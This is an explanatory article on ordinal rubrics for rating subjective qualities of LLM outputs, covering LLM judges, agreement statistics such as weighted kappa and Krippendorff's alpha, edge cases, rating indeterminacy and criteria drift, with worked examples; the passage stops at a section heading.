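# Ordinal rubrics for scoring subjective qualities of LLM outputs, and why the ratings are noisy

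## What does an ordinal rubric ask of a rater, and how is noise measured?

An ordinal rubric is a written guide for assigning a piece of work to one of a few ordered levels, such as a grade from 1 to 5. Teachers mark essays with such rubrics, and neurologists use similar scales to stage Alzheimer's disease. Developers of large language models (LLMs) now score their models' answers this way, because many qualities of an answer, such as clarity, elegance, simplicity or severity, can't be tested mechanically the way a program can. A rater has to read the answer and choose a level. Raters have done this for chatbot replies, news summaries and even mathematical proofs, but their ratings are noisy. Two people often give the same answer different levels, and one language model often does the same when run twice with identical instructions.

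A rater can be a person, called an annotator, or a language model, called an LLM judge. To use an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt containing the instructions, the user's question and the answer, and the model returns a level, sometimes with a short explanation. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes the LLM judge as the default way to evaluate generated text at scale. It is fast and costs far less than a team of annotators.

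### What a rubric contains

A rubric has a criterion, which is the quality the rater has to judge, and a set of levels. A careful author writes a level description for each level, stating what an answer must be like to receive it. Some authors add anchor examples, which are sample answers they have already placed on the scale. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) uses data from an instrument for observing teachers, whose four level descriptions are "predominantly weak", "more weaknesses than strengths", "more strengths than weaknesses" and "predominantly strong".

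Rubrics for LLM judges can contain much less. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three models rate the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. Their prompt defines coherence in one line and instructs the model to check whether the summary presents the article's key points clearly and logically, and to score it. It has no level descriptions or anchor examples, so it leaves the difference between a 3 and a 4 up to the model.

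The levels form an ordinal scale, which means we know their order but not whether the steps between them are equal. Moving a lesson from "more weaknesses than strengths" to "more strengths than weaknesses" may take a much larger improvement than moving it from there to "predominantly strong". Anyone who averages the digits 1 to 4 assumes equal steps, usually without saying so. Rao and Callison-Burch's software at least makes the assumption about spacing visible, because whoever writes the rubric must give each level an explicit value between 0 and 1 before the program adds up the scores.

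Raters can give one overall score or a separate score for each criterion. Educational researchers call these holistic and analytic scoring. Rao and Callison-Burch prefer analytic scoring, mainly because a rater who judges several qualities together tends to let an impression of one affect the scores for the others (a "halo effect"). Separate scores also help an evaluator find criteria that raters apply unreliably and help a developer see what to fix. Their software therefore sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call and combines the scores using weights, which can be negative for faults. The total depends on the weights someone chooses. Holistic scoring also involves weighting, but raters do it mentally, so two raters may weigh the same qualities differently without having to record how.

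In a rating, the rater places one answer on the scale without seeing any others. In a pairwise comparison, the rater decides which of two answers has more of the quality, sometimes with the option of a tie. Haldar and Hockenmaier used both methods. The judges rated the summaries, and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chatbot conversations, they chose between model A, model B and a tie. Comparisons don't use levels, so raters don't have to decide where one level ends and the next begins. But a single comparison gives little information, since the better of two answers may still be very bad. Calculating a score for each answer requires many comparisons and a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry.

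### Rating as a two-step act

A rating can be viewed as two steps. First, the rater reads the answer and forms an impression of how much of the quality it has. This impression can fall anywhere along a line, and points called thresholds divide the line into levels. The rater then reports the level in which the impression falls. A scale with five levels has four thresholds.

The picture comes from educational testing. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, worked out how to estimate a person's ability from test items that examiners mark in several grades, where earlier models mostly handled right and wrong. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, carried this graded response model over to LLM judges. In the educational setting the line is the examinee's ability, and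 each test item has its thresholds. In the new setting the line is the quality of the answer, and the thresholds belong to a judge working under a particular prompt. The probability that the judge gives an answer level $k$ or higher is

$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_k$ is the threshold for level $k$, and $\alpha$ expresses how sharply the judge separates answers on the two sides of a threshold. To get the probability of exactly level $k$, one subtracts the probability of level $k+1$ or higher.

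Suppose the threshold for a 4 is 1.0, the threshold for a 5 is 2.5, and an answer has quality 1.5, which puts it in level 4. With $\alpha = 2$, the judge gives it a 4 about 61% of the time, a 5 about 12% of the time, and a 3 or lower about 27% of the time. A sharper judge, with $\alpha = 6$, gives it a 4 about 95% of the time. But an answer exactly on a threshold is rated above it half the time and below it half the time, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

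Samejima acknowledged that the line in such a model has no natural unit or zero, so one can say that examinee A is more able than B and that B is more able than C, but not that the two gaps are equal. Choi and colleagues set the unit and zero by convention, assuming that the qualities of the answers follow a standard normal distribution, but the levels remain ordinal.

A good fit also would not show that raters, especially language models, actually work in two steps. The formula is the same whether the impression varies against fixed thresholds or the thresholds shift together around a fixed impression. The model is useful because it separates several things that can go wrong.

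### Where errors enter

Two annotators rating simplicity may interpret the criterion differently. If one rewards short answers and the other rewards answers that a beginner can follow, they are rating along different dimensions, and adjusting their thresholds will not reconcile their ratings.

Annotators who do mean the same thing may still place the thresholds between levels differently. A severe rater sets every threshold high and so gives nearly everything a lower level than a lenient rater would. This constant tendency to rate higher or lower than others is called an *offset*. Thresholds can also differ unevenly. Many raters avoid the ends of the scale, and Choi and colleagues discuss the case of a judge that uses only the top three of five levels.

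Rubric writers describe each level to fix the thresholds between levels, but this only partly works. An *edge case* is an answer that fits no level in the rubric, or fits more than one. The rater then has to improvise a threshold, and another rater may improvise a different one. *Rubric completeness* is the extent to which the rubric's text determines the level of every answer that raters will see.

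The impression itself can also be wrong because of a *background-knowledge gap*, meaning that the rater lacks knowledge the rubric's author took for granted. If the top level is for proofs with no unnecessary steps, a rater who cannot tell which steps are necessary has no basis for awarding it. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, notes that legal texts often need expert annotators because experts apply specialised concepts consistently where others misread them. A rater who responds to the gap by guessing will make errors in both directions, while one who marks down whatever looks unfamiliar will produce an offset.

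Ratings also vary by chance. Language models usually choose each word by drawing from a probability distribution, so a judge may give the same answer a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, even with the same prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each of their judges three times under unchanged settings. On MT-Bench, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, reached the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. A developer can make the output repeat by switching off the random drawing, but that doesn't make the judgment stable. Choi and colleagues set the randomness to its minimum and made trivial changes to the prompt, adding typos and line breaks and substituting synonyms. Each of the seven models exceeded the study's 10% limit for acceptable variation on at least one criterion.

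*Scatter* is the differences between ratings that have no consistent direction. It comes from chance, improvised thresholds, and conflicting interpretations of the criterion. An evaluator normally doesn't see these causes, only a table of the assigned levels, with a row for each answer and a column for each rater or run.

### What each statistic counts as disagreement

Here is a small table of that kind. Three raters have placed the same ten answers on a scale from 0 to 5.

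| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Rater B scores every answer one level lower than Rater A. Rater C also differs from A by one level on every answer, but scores five higher and five lower.

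*Exact agreement* is the share of answers to which two raters give the same level. It is zero for A and B and for A and C. It counts a difference of one level the same as a difference of five, so many evaluators also report the share of answers on which two raters come within one level of each other. Here that share is 100% for both pairs. The two figures can also differ widely in real data. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 chatbot conversations with four ordinal criteria. It matched the reference level in 38 to 58% of cases, depending on the criterion, and came within one level in 85 to 93%. The higher range is weak evidence of good judgment, because on a five-level scale a judge that answers 3 every time is within one level whenever the reference is 2, 3 or 4.

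Raters can also agree by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe two raters who choose between two labels and each use one of them 95% of the time. If they picked labels at random at those rates, they would agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly lower than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, one of the earliest and most widely used corrections for this, rescales exact agreement so that chance-level agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

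*Quadratic-weighted kappa* adds partial credit for near misses. According to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of studies in that field, it is the measure that researchers there report most often. Its formula is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one rater gives level $i$ and the other gives level $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share one would expect if somebody shuffled the two raters' levels and paired them at random. Because of the square, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one.

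In the example, every gap is one level, so the numerator is 1 for both pairs. The denominator is the sum of the variances of the two raters' levels and the squared difference between their averages. For A and B, that is 1.56 + 1.56 + 1 = 4.12, so kappa is 1 − 1/4.12, or about 0.76. A and C have the same average, so their denominator is 1.56 + 1.36 = 2.92 and kappa is about 0.66.

B has a higher kappa than C, although both miss by one level every time. B's offset raises the denominator as well as the numerator, because it also pushes randomly paired levels further apart. How much an offset lowers kappa also depends on the batch of answers. If A had given five 3s and five 4s, with B again one level lower throughout, kappa would have dropped to 0.33. A kappa therefore applies to a particular set of raters and answers, and it will not carry over to a batch where the answers are more alike.

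An older objection to the weights is that squaring the gaps treats the levels as equally spaced numbers, which an ordinal scale does not justify. De Raadt and colleagues cite psychometricians who advise against weighted kappas because any choice of weights is arbitrary.

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the levels of two raters follow a rising straight line. It doesn't change if one rater's levels are all shifted by a constant or proportionally compressed into a narrower range. For A and B it is exactly 1, and for A and C it is about 0.66. James warns that correlation therefore measures association and should not be treated as agreement. The essay-scoring synthesis makes the same criticism of its own field, where Pearson correlation is the second most common statistic.

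*Kendall's tau* ignores the distances between ratings and depends only on whether the two raters put each pair of answers in the same order. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on testing the reliability of LLM judges, gives the simplest version, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. Ratings on a short scale produce many ties, which keep this version below 1. A and B would get 39/45, about 0.87, although B reproduces A's order perfectly. A version called tau-b corrects for ties and gives them 1. Of the 39 pairs that A separates, C keeps the order of 27, reverses 6 and gives both answers the same rating in the other 6. The tau-b for A and C is about 0.55.

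*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form as weighted kappa: one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It accepts any number of raters and allows missing ratings, both common when annotators divide the work. Haldar and Hockenmaier could use it to measure a single judge's consistency by treating three runs as three raters. The evaluator chooses how to measure the distance between two levels. For unordered labels, every mismatch counts the same. For ordinal levels, the distance grows with the number of ratings that lie between the two levels, and alpha uses its square. The pooled ratings of A and C cluster around 3 and 4, so a mismatch between 3 and 4 counts more than three times as much as one between 1 and 2. Ordinal alpha is about 0.75 for A and B and about 0.68 for A and C.

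The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from unexplained error. Of the several versions of the ICC, the two that matter most are absolute agreement, which counts differences between the raters' averages as error, and consistency, which ignores them. A and B get 0.78 under absolute agreement and 1 under consistency. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose absolute agreement to compare twelve annotators with six LLM judges because Pearson correlation misses shifts in calibration.

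An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of a panel. For A and C, the single-rater ICC is 0.68, but the ICC for the average of their two ratings is 0.81 because averaging cancels some of the scatter. A published ICC of 0.8 may therefore come from good individual raters or from averaging the ratings of enough mediocre ones.

| Statistic | What counts as disagreement | A and B | A and C |
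|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Any difference of level | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | Departure from a rising straight line | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Squared gap in levels, relative to chance | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordinal) | Squared count of ratings between the two levels, relative to chance | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| ICC (absolute agreement, single rater) | Variation that does not come from the answers | 0.78 | 0.68 |
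| Kendall's tau-b | Pairs of answers in a different order | 1.00 | 0.55 |

B shows pure offset, so adding one level to each of B's ratings removes the disagreement with A. C shows scatter, which can't be corrected this way because C's other ratings give no way to tell which answers are a level too high. Which does more harm depends on how the ratings are used. If one rater rates everything and only the order of the answers matters, B is as good as A, and C is clearly worse. If answers need a 3 to pass, A passes seven and B only four. C also passes seven, but A would have failed one of them. Offset is also dangerous when A rates one model's answers and B rates another's, because the second model then appears a level worse only because B rated it.

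The choice of statistic seems to matter less in practice than the example suggests. De Raadt and colleagues compared seven coefficients on simulated ratings and two real datasets, and found that quadratic-weighted kappa and the correlation coefficients mostly led to the same conclusion about the raters. These formulas give nearly equal values when raters have similar averages and variances, as most of the raters in the study did. Even so, two observers who rated the same teacher on 35 items agreed exactly on 77% of them and received 0.61 from Cohen's kappa, 0.77 from quadratic-weighted kappa and 0.83 from Pearson correlation. Whenever they disagreed, the same observer scored one level higher. The labels researchers attach to these numbers, such as "moderate" or "substantial" agreement, therefore cannot mean the same thing for every coefficient.

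There is less reason to expect similar averages with LLM judges. On Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash was too generous overall, yet its ranking of the conversations stayed close to the reference ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation alone would have hidden this offset. It is safer to choose a statistic for each use of the ratings. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that produce charts, compares its LLM judge with annotators using weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for single decisions under the rubric, absolute-agreement ICC for the total score of each task, and tau-b for the final ranking of the agents. A judge may do well on the ranking and badly on the single decisions, which could be acceptable to a developer who only wants to pick the best agent.

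### Reliability and validity

All these statistics measure *reliability*, which is how far ratings repeat when the rater or the run changes. *Validity* is how far ratings measure the quality the rubric is supposed to be about. Reliability is necessary for validity, since a judge whose levels change at random from run to run cannot be tracking anything, but it is not sufficient. If a rubric defined clarity by sentence length, raters could apply it with almost perfect agreement and still be measuring only sentence length. James points out that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that low agreement may reflect an ambiguity in the answers themselves, in which case careful raters ought to differ.

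Comparing an LLM judge's ratings with those of human annotators partly tests the judge's validity, but only as far as the annotators' own ratings are valid. The comparison can reveal disagreement that a reliability measure does not detect. Choi and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge summaries, dialogues and computer-generated images. They measured reliability as the share of variation in the estimated quality scores that reflects differences between the items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. For images, reliability was very high, between 0.80 and 0.96, but the models' ratings had almost no correlation with those of human annotators. For text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5.

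The thresholds help explain the difference. For the coherence of summaries, the quality implied by each model's ratings rose steadily with the human ratings, but at a different rate, so models and people seem to have judged the same thing on different scales. For the visual quality of edited images, the implied quality levelled off or even fell as the human ratings rose. Choi and colleagues suggest that the models attend to different aspects of an image than people do. Recalibrating the thresholds could bring the models' summary ratings closer to the annotators', but it would not fix the image ratings, because the models rank the images differently from people. A near-zero correlation alone does not show whether the models or the people judged the quality named in the rubric more accurately.

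## Why do written levels leave cases undecided?

People usually write a rubric's level descriptions before reading most of the answers, so they have to guess what the answers will be like. Answers that don't match the guess become edge cases, which a rater can't settle by reading more carefully.

### Where the text runs out

The plainest gap is a feature that matters but that the rubric leaves out. CHARM-100, the set of synthetic chatbot conversations on which Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash, contains an example. It has reference labels for six criteria, and a second annotation pass labelled 50 of the conversations again without access to them. Factual accuracy has only two options, met and unmet, so it might look like the safest of the six criteria. Yet Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.622. The disagreements were typically about replies that left something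 out: one annotation treated the omission as a factual gap and the other did not. Both positions are reasonable unless the guidelines settle whether a reply made up entirely of true sentences can be inaccurate. Naturalness sounds more subjective, but its kappa was 0.870. (That figure is a weighted kappa, so it isn't directly comparable.)

Different features of a reply can also point to different levels. The options for response length in CHARM-100 are "too brief", "too verbose" and "just right", and some of the replies have a long preamble before the useful content. A rater who goes by word count may call such a reply "just right", one who goes by the share of filler will call it "too verbose", and one who counts only the useful part might call it "too brief". Response length had the lowest kappa of the six criteria, 0.506, though Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this mainly to the boundary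 between "too brief" and "just right".

Many levels depend on a word with no agreed cut-off, such as "mostly", "minor" or "moderately". In CHARM-100, 34 replies have the reference label "moderately helpful", and Gemini 3 Flash rated 31 of them "very helpful". It also rated as "very specific" all 21 of the "moderately specific" replies on which it could be scored. The model may be lenient, but the words "moderately" and "very" also don't specify where one level ends and the next begins.

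A level description may also combine conditions that don't always occur together. Suppose the top level for clarity describes answers that are short, well organised and free of jargon, and the bottom level describes answers that are long, muddled and technical. A short, well-organised answer full of jargon meets two of the three conditions for the top level and one for the bottom, so raters have to decide for themselves how much each condition counts.

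Finally, an answer may be of a kind the rubric's author never imagined. A chatbot that politely refuses a dangerous request gives no help, but refusing is the right response. A helpfulness scale written for ordinary questions has no obvious place for such a reply. Rao and Callison-Burch deliberately included these refusals among their edge cases, along with advice that is correct but for the wrong country or climate.

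Some of these gaps come from ambiguity and others from vagueness, a distinction that *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) takes from the philosophy of language. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings, as "harmful" does when it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning but no exact boundary. Many terms are both, since someone who has settled on emotional harm still has to decide how much distress counts. An author can remove an ambiguity by writing down which meaning is intended. Vagueness is harder to remove, because even a more precise boundary has answers close to it on both sides.

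### Two proofs and the hardest concept used

Suppose a rubric grades the difficulty of mathematical proofs by a seemingly objective criterion, the "hardest concept used". Level 0 is for everyday arithmetic, 1 for school mathematics, 2 for the first year of university, 3 for later undergraduate courses, 4 for graduate courses and 5 for current research.

Raters receive two proofs that infinitely many primes end in the digit 1, as 11, 31 and 41 do. One proof is a single line citing a theorem that Dirichlet proved in 1837: if two whole numbers $a$ and $d$ have no common factor, the sequence $a, a+d, a+2d, \dots$ contains infinitely many primes. Taking $a = 1$ and $d = 10$ gives the result. A bright school pupil can understand the theorem, but its usual proof requires infinite series of complex numbers, which we can place at level 4.

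The other proof takes a page and uses only division with remainders. It starts with a list of primes ending in 1 that is assumed to be complete. Multiplying these primes together and then by 10 gives a number $x$. Every prime factor of $x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + x + 1$ ends in 1 and is missing from the list, which is a contradiction. Each step is elementary. The hard part is thinking of that expression, and a rater might place an idea like this at level 3.

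To score the proofs, a rater has to decide whether citing a theorem also "uses" the concepts needed to prove it, and whether a clever idea counts as a "concept", because the criterion leaves both questions open.

| How the rater reads the criterion | One-line proof | Page-long proof |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a theorem uses only its statement; ideas don't count | 1 | 1 |
| Citing a theorem uses its proof as well; ideas don't count | 4 | 1 |
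| Citing a theorem uses only its statement; ideas count | 1 | 3 |
| Citing a theorem uses its proof as well; ideas count | 4 | 3 |

These four raters may agree on every mathematical fact about the proofs. Yet some give the one-line proof a 1 and others give it a 4, and they disagree about which proof is harder.

The author could add a rule that a cited theorem counts at the level of the course that teaches its proof. The one-line proof would then get a 4. But many school-level arguments use the fact that a whole number splits into primes in only one way, and the proof of that fact is taught at university, so the rule would also move all those arguments up to level 2. If the author then exempts "standard" facts, raters must decide which facts are standard, and a number theorist could well include Dirichlet's theorem.

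A rule that original ideas count as concepts would move the page-long proof above level 1. But raters would then need to know who has to find the idea original, because specialists know the expression as a cyclotomic polynomial and would think to use it immediately. The scale also describes its levels in terms of courses, so a rater can't tell from it how high to place an idea that no course teaches.

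Suppose the author adds a rule that the highest applicable level wins. This settles proofs that are hard in one respect and easy in another, but it also gives a 4 to an easy proof that mentions Dirichlet's theorem in passing. Restricting the rule to theorems that the proof *needs* would exclude the passing mention, but it would reopen the case of the one-line proof, because the page-long proof shows that the result can be proved without Dirichlet's theorem.

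A rule is still worth adding if it settles many of the answers that raters will see and few of those answers fall near the new boundary it creates. Raters using a rubric for school homework may never see an answer that involves Dirichlet's theorem, so the rubric's author can ignore the problem.

### When more than one level is defensible

Sometimes a rater understands the rubric, reads the answer carefully and still finds two levels reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It is a problem for the usual way of testing an LLM judge, which assumes that each answer has a single correct rating. The usual test combines several human ratings of each answer into one "gold" rating and counts how often the judge matches it.

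The usual instruction is a *forced choice*, meaning that the rater must pick exactly one level. Guerdan and colleagues compare it with a *response set*, in which the rater marks every level that is reasonable. An earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three sources of variation in human ratings. People may interpret the task differently, they may make careless mistakes, and if they find several options reasonable they still have to pick one. For a single answer, the model is

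$$O = F\,(E\,\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ lists the share of raters who would, after careful reflection, endorse each possible set of levels. The matrix $E$ adds careless mistakes, and $F$ gives the probability that a rater with a given set in mind reports each single level. The result $O$ is the distribution of forced choices, which is usually all an evaluator collects.

$F$ can mislead even when annotators make no careless mistakes. Suppose that, of 100 annotators, 20 consider only level 3 reasonable, 20 consider only level 4 reasonable, and 60 accept both. Those who accept both report the lower level four times out of five because it feels safer, so 68 annotators report a 3 and 32 report a 4. Suppose also that a judge finds the same levels reasonable in the same proportions over repeated runs, but reports the higher level four times out of five when it accepts both. It gives a 3 in 32%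 of runs and a 4 in 68%. The evaluator sees a judge that disagrees with the majority, although the judge and the annotators differ only in how they break ties.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake. Another judge might never accept both levels, and consider only 3 reasonable in 68% of runs and only 4 reasonable in the other 32%. Its forced choices match the annotators' perfectly, but it regards a 4 as defensible in only 32% of runs, while 80% of the annotators do. An evaluator who has only forced choices would select the wrong judge.

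This happens with real judges too. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine language models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges chosen by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. The loss should be small where nearly every answer has only one defensible rating.

Response sets take more effort. A scale with five levels has 31 possible sets, or 15 if raters may only mark neighbouring levels. For a yes-or-no question, the earlier version of the paper describes an easier fix, which is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

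### Criteria that change during rating

A rater's standard can also change during rating, because people often work out what they want from an answer by reading answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this *criteria drift* after watching nine developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. The model extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described them. The developers rated outputs with a thumbs up or down and had up to 40 minutes to arrive at a set of checks they liked.

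Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for instance, began with the criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and rejected any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to accept an output if *most* of its entities were proper nouns. The same person could therefore fail an output early in the session and pass it later.

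One developer twice gave a thumbs down to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This makes the ratings more reliable but less valid, because they reflect a standard the rater no longer holds. A rater can instead change the standard and regrade the earlier outputs, as teachers sometimes do when a batch of essays reveals a common error that their marking scheme missed.

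The session also exposed an ambiguity in the developers' wording that they had not noticed. All nine had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that the model should not extract "Nike" at all if the tweet contained "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" as long as the hash sign was gone. Both received the same code, which searched the output for a hash sign and matched only one developer's grades.

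Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled after another hour or two, because the developers were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing the meaning of a law. The study covered only nine developers in one short session, so it can't establish how often criteria keep changing, and a task with stable outputs may well reach a stable rubric. But the study undermines the common plan of fixing a rubric before collecting ratings.

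Trying the rubric on a few answers before the main round can catch some of the drift early. Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *SCICONVBENCH* for a benchmark that tests whether models clarify incomplete or contradictory requests in computational science. An expert annotator scored five trial cases, and the team compared those scores with ones it had agreed on in advance. Where they differed, the team kept its own scores and tightened the rubric's wording on how to count a model's clarifying questions and when a final specification that only partly preserves the user's intention earns half a point.

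The annotator then scored 80 more cases with the reworded rubric and still flagged five as ambiguous. With only one annotator, nobody knows how many of the other 75 someone else would have read differently. The LLM judges that scored the same cases give some idea. One rubric item gives credit when the model explicitly warns that two parts of a request contradict each other, but not when the contradiction comes up only indirectly in a question. In one case, the tested model pointed out that the description specified one type of element and the input file another, then asked which to use. The annotator and GPT-5.2 gave full credit for this combination of warning and question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none.

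### What a written rubric changed in a clinical study

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) study AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. To find out which mistakes matter, they needed to grade possible errors, such as a missing allergy, as critical, supporting or peripheral. They measured how much graders disagreed without a rubric, and then wrote one.

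Two language models, successive generations of one family, first graded the same 171 items without a written rubric. They agreed on 66%, but chance would have produced about 59%, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.177. One model called 52 items supporting, and the other called 37 of those critical. Because most of the disagreement ran in this direction, it looks more like a systematic offset between the models than random scatter.

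The rubric by Fox and colleagues grades an error by how much it would matter to the patient or to the next clinician who reads the note. It defines three grades, with examples of each, and then gives tests to apply in a fixed order. An error is critical if a competent doctor would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safety net, even if today's treatment stays the same. An error that only weakens the note as a record is supporting, and any other error is peripheral. A grader who is still torn between two grades chooses the lower one. Because the tests are ordered, the grader doesn't have to weigh the two respects when an error seems trivial in one and serious in another.

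With this rubric, two models from different families graded 683 items and reached a kappa of 0.662. The rubric accounts for only part of the rise from 0.177, because the graders and the items also changed. In a fairer comparison, using the original design, kappa rose to between 0.50 and 0.56, which is still a large improvement. Imperfect matching of the items explains part of the remaining gap.

The rubric also changed the grades. On 472 items that one model family graded both ways, the share of critical grades rose from 51% without the rubric to 64% with it, despite the instruction to choose the lower grade when in doubt. Fox and colleagues attribute the rise to the rubric's tests for action and safety, which apply to many errors. The wording of such a rubric therefore affects how severe the average error looks. A reader comparing "critical" errors across two studies would need to know whether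 both used the same rubric text.

Human graders using the rubric also agreed with most of the rubric-based grades, but not all. An independent clinician, grading blind, matched the rubric-based grade on 9 of 12 findings, and a physician on the research team matched it on 16 of 20. All the other grades were one level away, but the independent clinician tended to grade lower and the physician higher. The two models still disagreed on 92 of the 683 items, or 13.5%. The rubric leaves graders to interpret words like "plausibly" and "materially", which may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A later section covers studies that tested particular changes to rubrics more directly.

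### Returning a single level

An LLM judge normally returns one level even for an answer that could reasonably have received another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this ambiguity collapse. A model applies one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, without the discussion through which people would usually work out its meaning. Their example is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to find library books depicting "sex acts", which state law prohibited. The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no from the model doesn't show the librarian that.

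People also settle ambiguous cases, often badly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that a model does so on a much larger scale, that users tend to treat its polished answer as final, and that nobody can appeal against it as they could against a court's ruling. These objections matter more for some uses than others. Scoring a few borderline replies wrongly does little harm when a developer is scoring ten thousand chatbot replies to choose between two prompts, but an applicant whom a hiring tool has rated "unqualified" may lose a job because of how the tool interpreted that word.

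A rule can leave a case undecided even when judges agree on it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues had several judge models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The judges disagreed about the principle on humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues treat this as inconsistency and propose refining the rules until it disappears. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflects moral positions that reasonable people hold, and that it would be worse if all the judges shared one reading, because then nobody would notice that there was a choice. Which view is right depends on the rule. If judges disagree about whether a hash sign counts as a hashtag, someone should simply decide. But rewording a principle about the good of humanity until every judge agrees would mean taking a side in a moral dispute.

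Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. A filter has to block a reply or let it through, and a leaderboard needs a score. But needing a decision is no reason to discard the information that it was close. In the clinical study, the researchers gave each of the 92 disputed items the lower of its two grades and flagged the disagreement in the data, so anyone who uses the benchmark can check whether a result depends on those items.

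A judge can also decline to choose. Rao and Callison-Burch built this into their software as a "cannot assess" verdict, and the user decides in advance whether it removes the criterion from the total, counts as zero, earns partial credit or counts as a failure. Removing the criterion helps an answer that would have done badly on it. The judge must also decide which cases are unsuitable for rating. CHARM-100 has a "not applicable" option for specificity, meant for questions that don't call for concrete recommendations. It appears on 9 conversations in the reference labels and 16 in Gemini 3 Flash's ratings, but only 6 conversations are in both groups.

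## What happens when the rater lacks knowledge the rubric assumes?

A rater who lacks knowledge the rubric assumes has to guess a level, unless the rubric allows abstaining. The rater may not know the subject, the population whose work sets the standard, or the unwritten conventions that experienced annotators follow.

Subject knowledge lets a rater tell whether an answer is right, or whether the technique in a proof is standard. "Contains no errors" is a clear level description, but a rater who can't recognise errors can't use it.

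*Knowledge of the reference population* matters because words like "strong" and "fluent" compare an answer with other people's work, and many rubrics don't specify which people. An essay with a dozen grammar mistakes would be poor for a journalist but might be excellent for a pupil in a second year of English. A rater can spot every mistake and still not know what score to give. The same is true of rating difficulty, because how hard a problem is depends on who is solving it.

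*Unwritten conventions* form when annotators train together and talk through borderline answers. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example from the Thai bar exam. A candidate reached the right conclusions but never named Section 1023/1, the provision that decides the case. One examiner objected to the omission. The other considered the provision implicit and accepted the reasoning. Three LLM judges all noticed the missing citation and put the answer in the tier for a correct result with acceptable reasoning. Nobody disputed what the candidate had written, but the two examiners apparently lacked the shared convention they needed on whether a candidate must cite the provision by number.

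### Guessing separately and guessing alike

Suppose a rubric gives a proof a 3 if its main technique is standard and a 4 if it is unusual, and none of the ten raters has seen the technique before. If each rater guesses independently, the scores will scatter, with about half of them 3s and half 4s.

But the raters may all assume that a technique they haven't seen before is unusual. Then all ten give a 4, and if the technique is standard, every rating is one level too high. Because the raters agree perfectly, only a comparison with someone who knows the field can reveal this shared error. Adding more raters who guess the same way won't remove it.

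LLM judges may be especially prone to guess alike, since their developers train them on much of the same text.

### Judging answers to questions the judge can't answer

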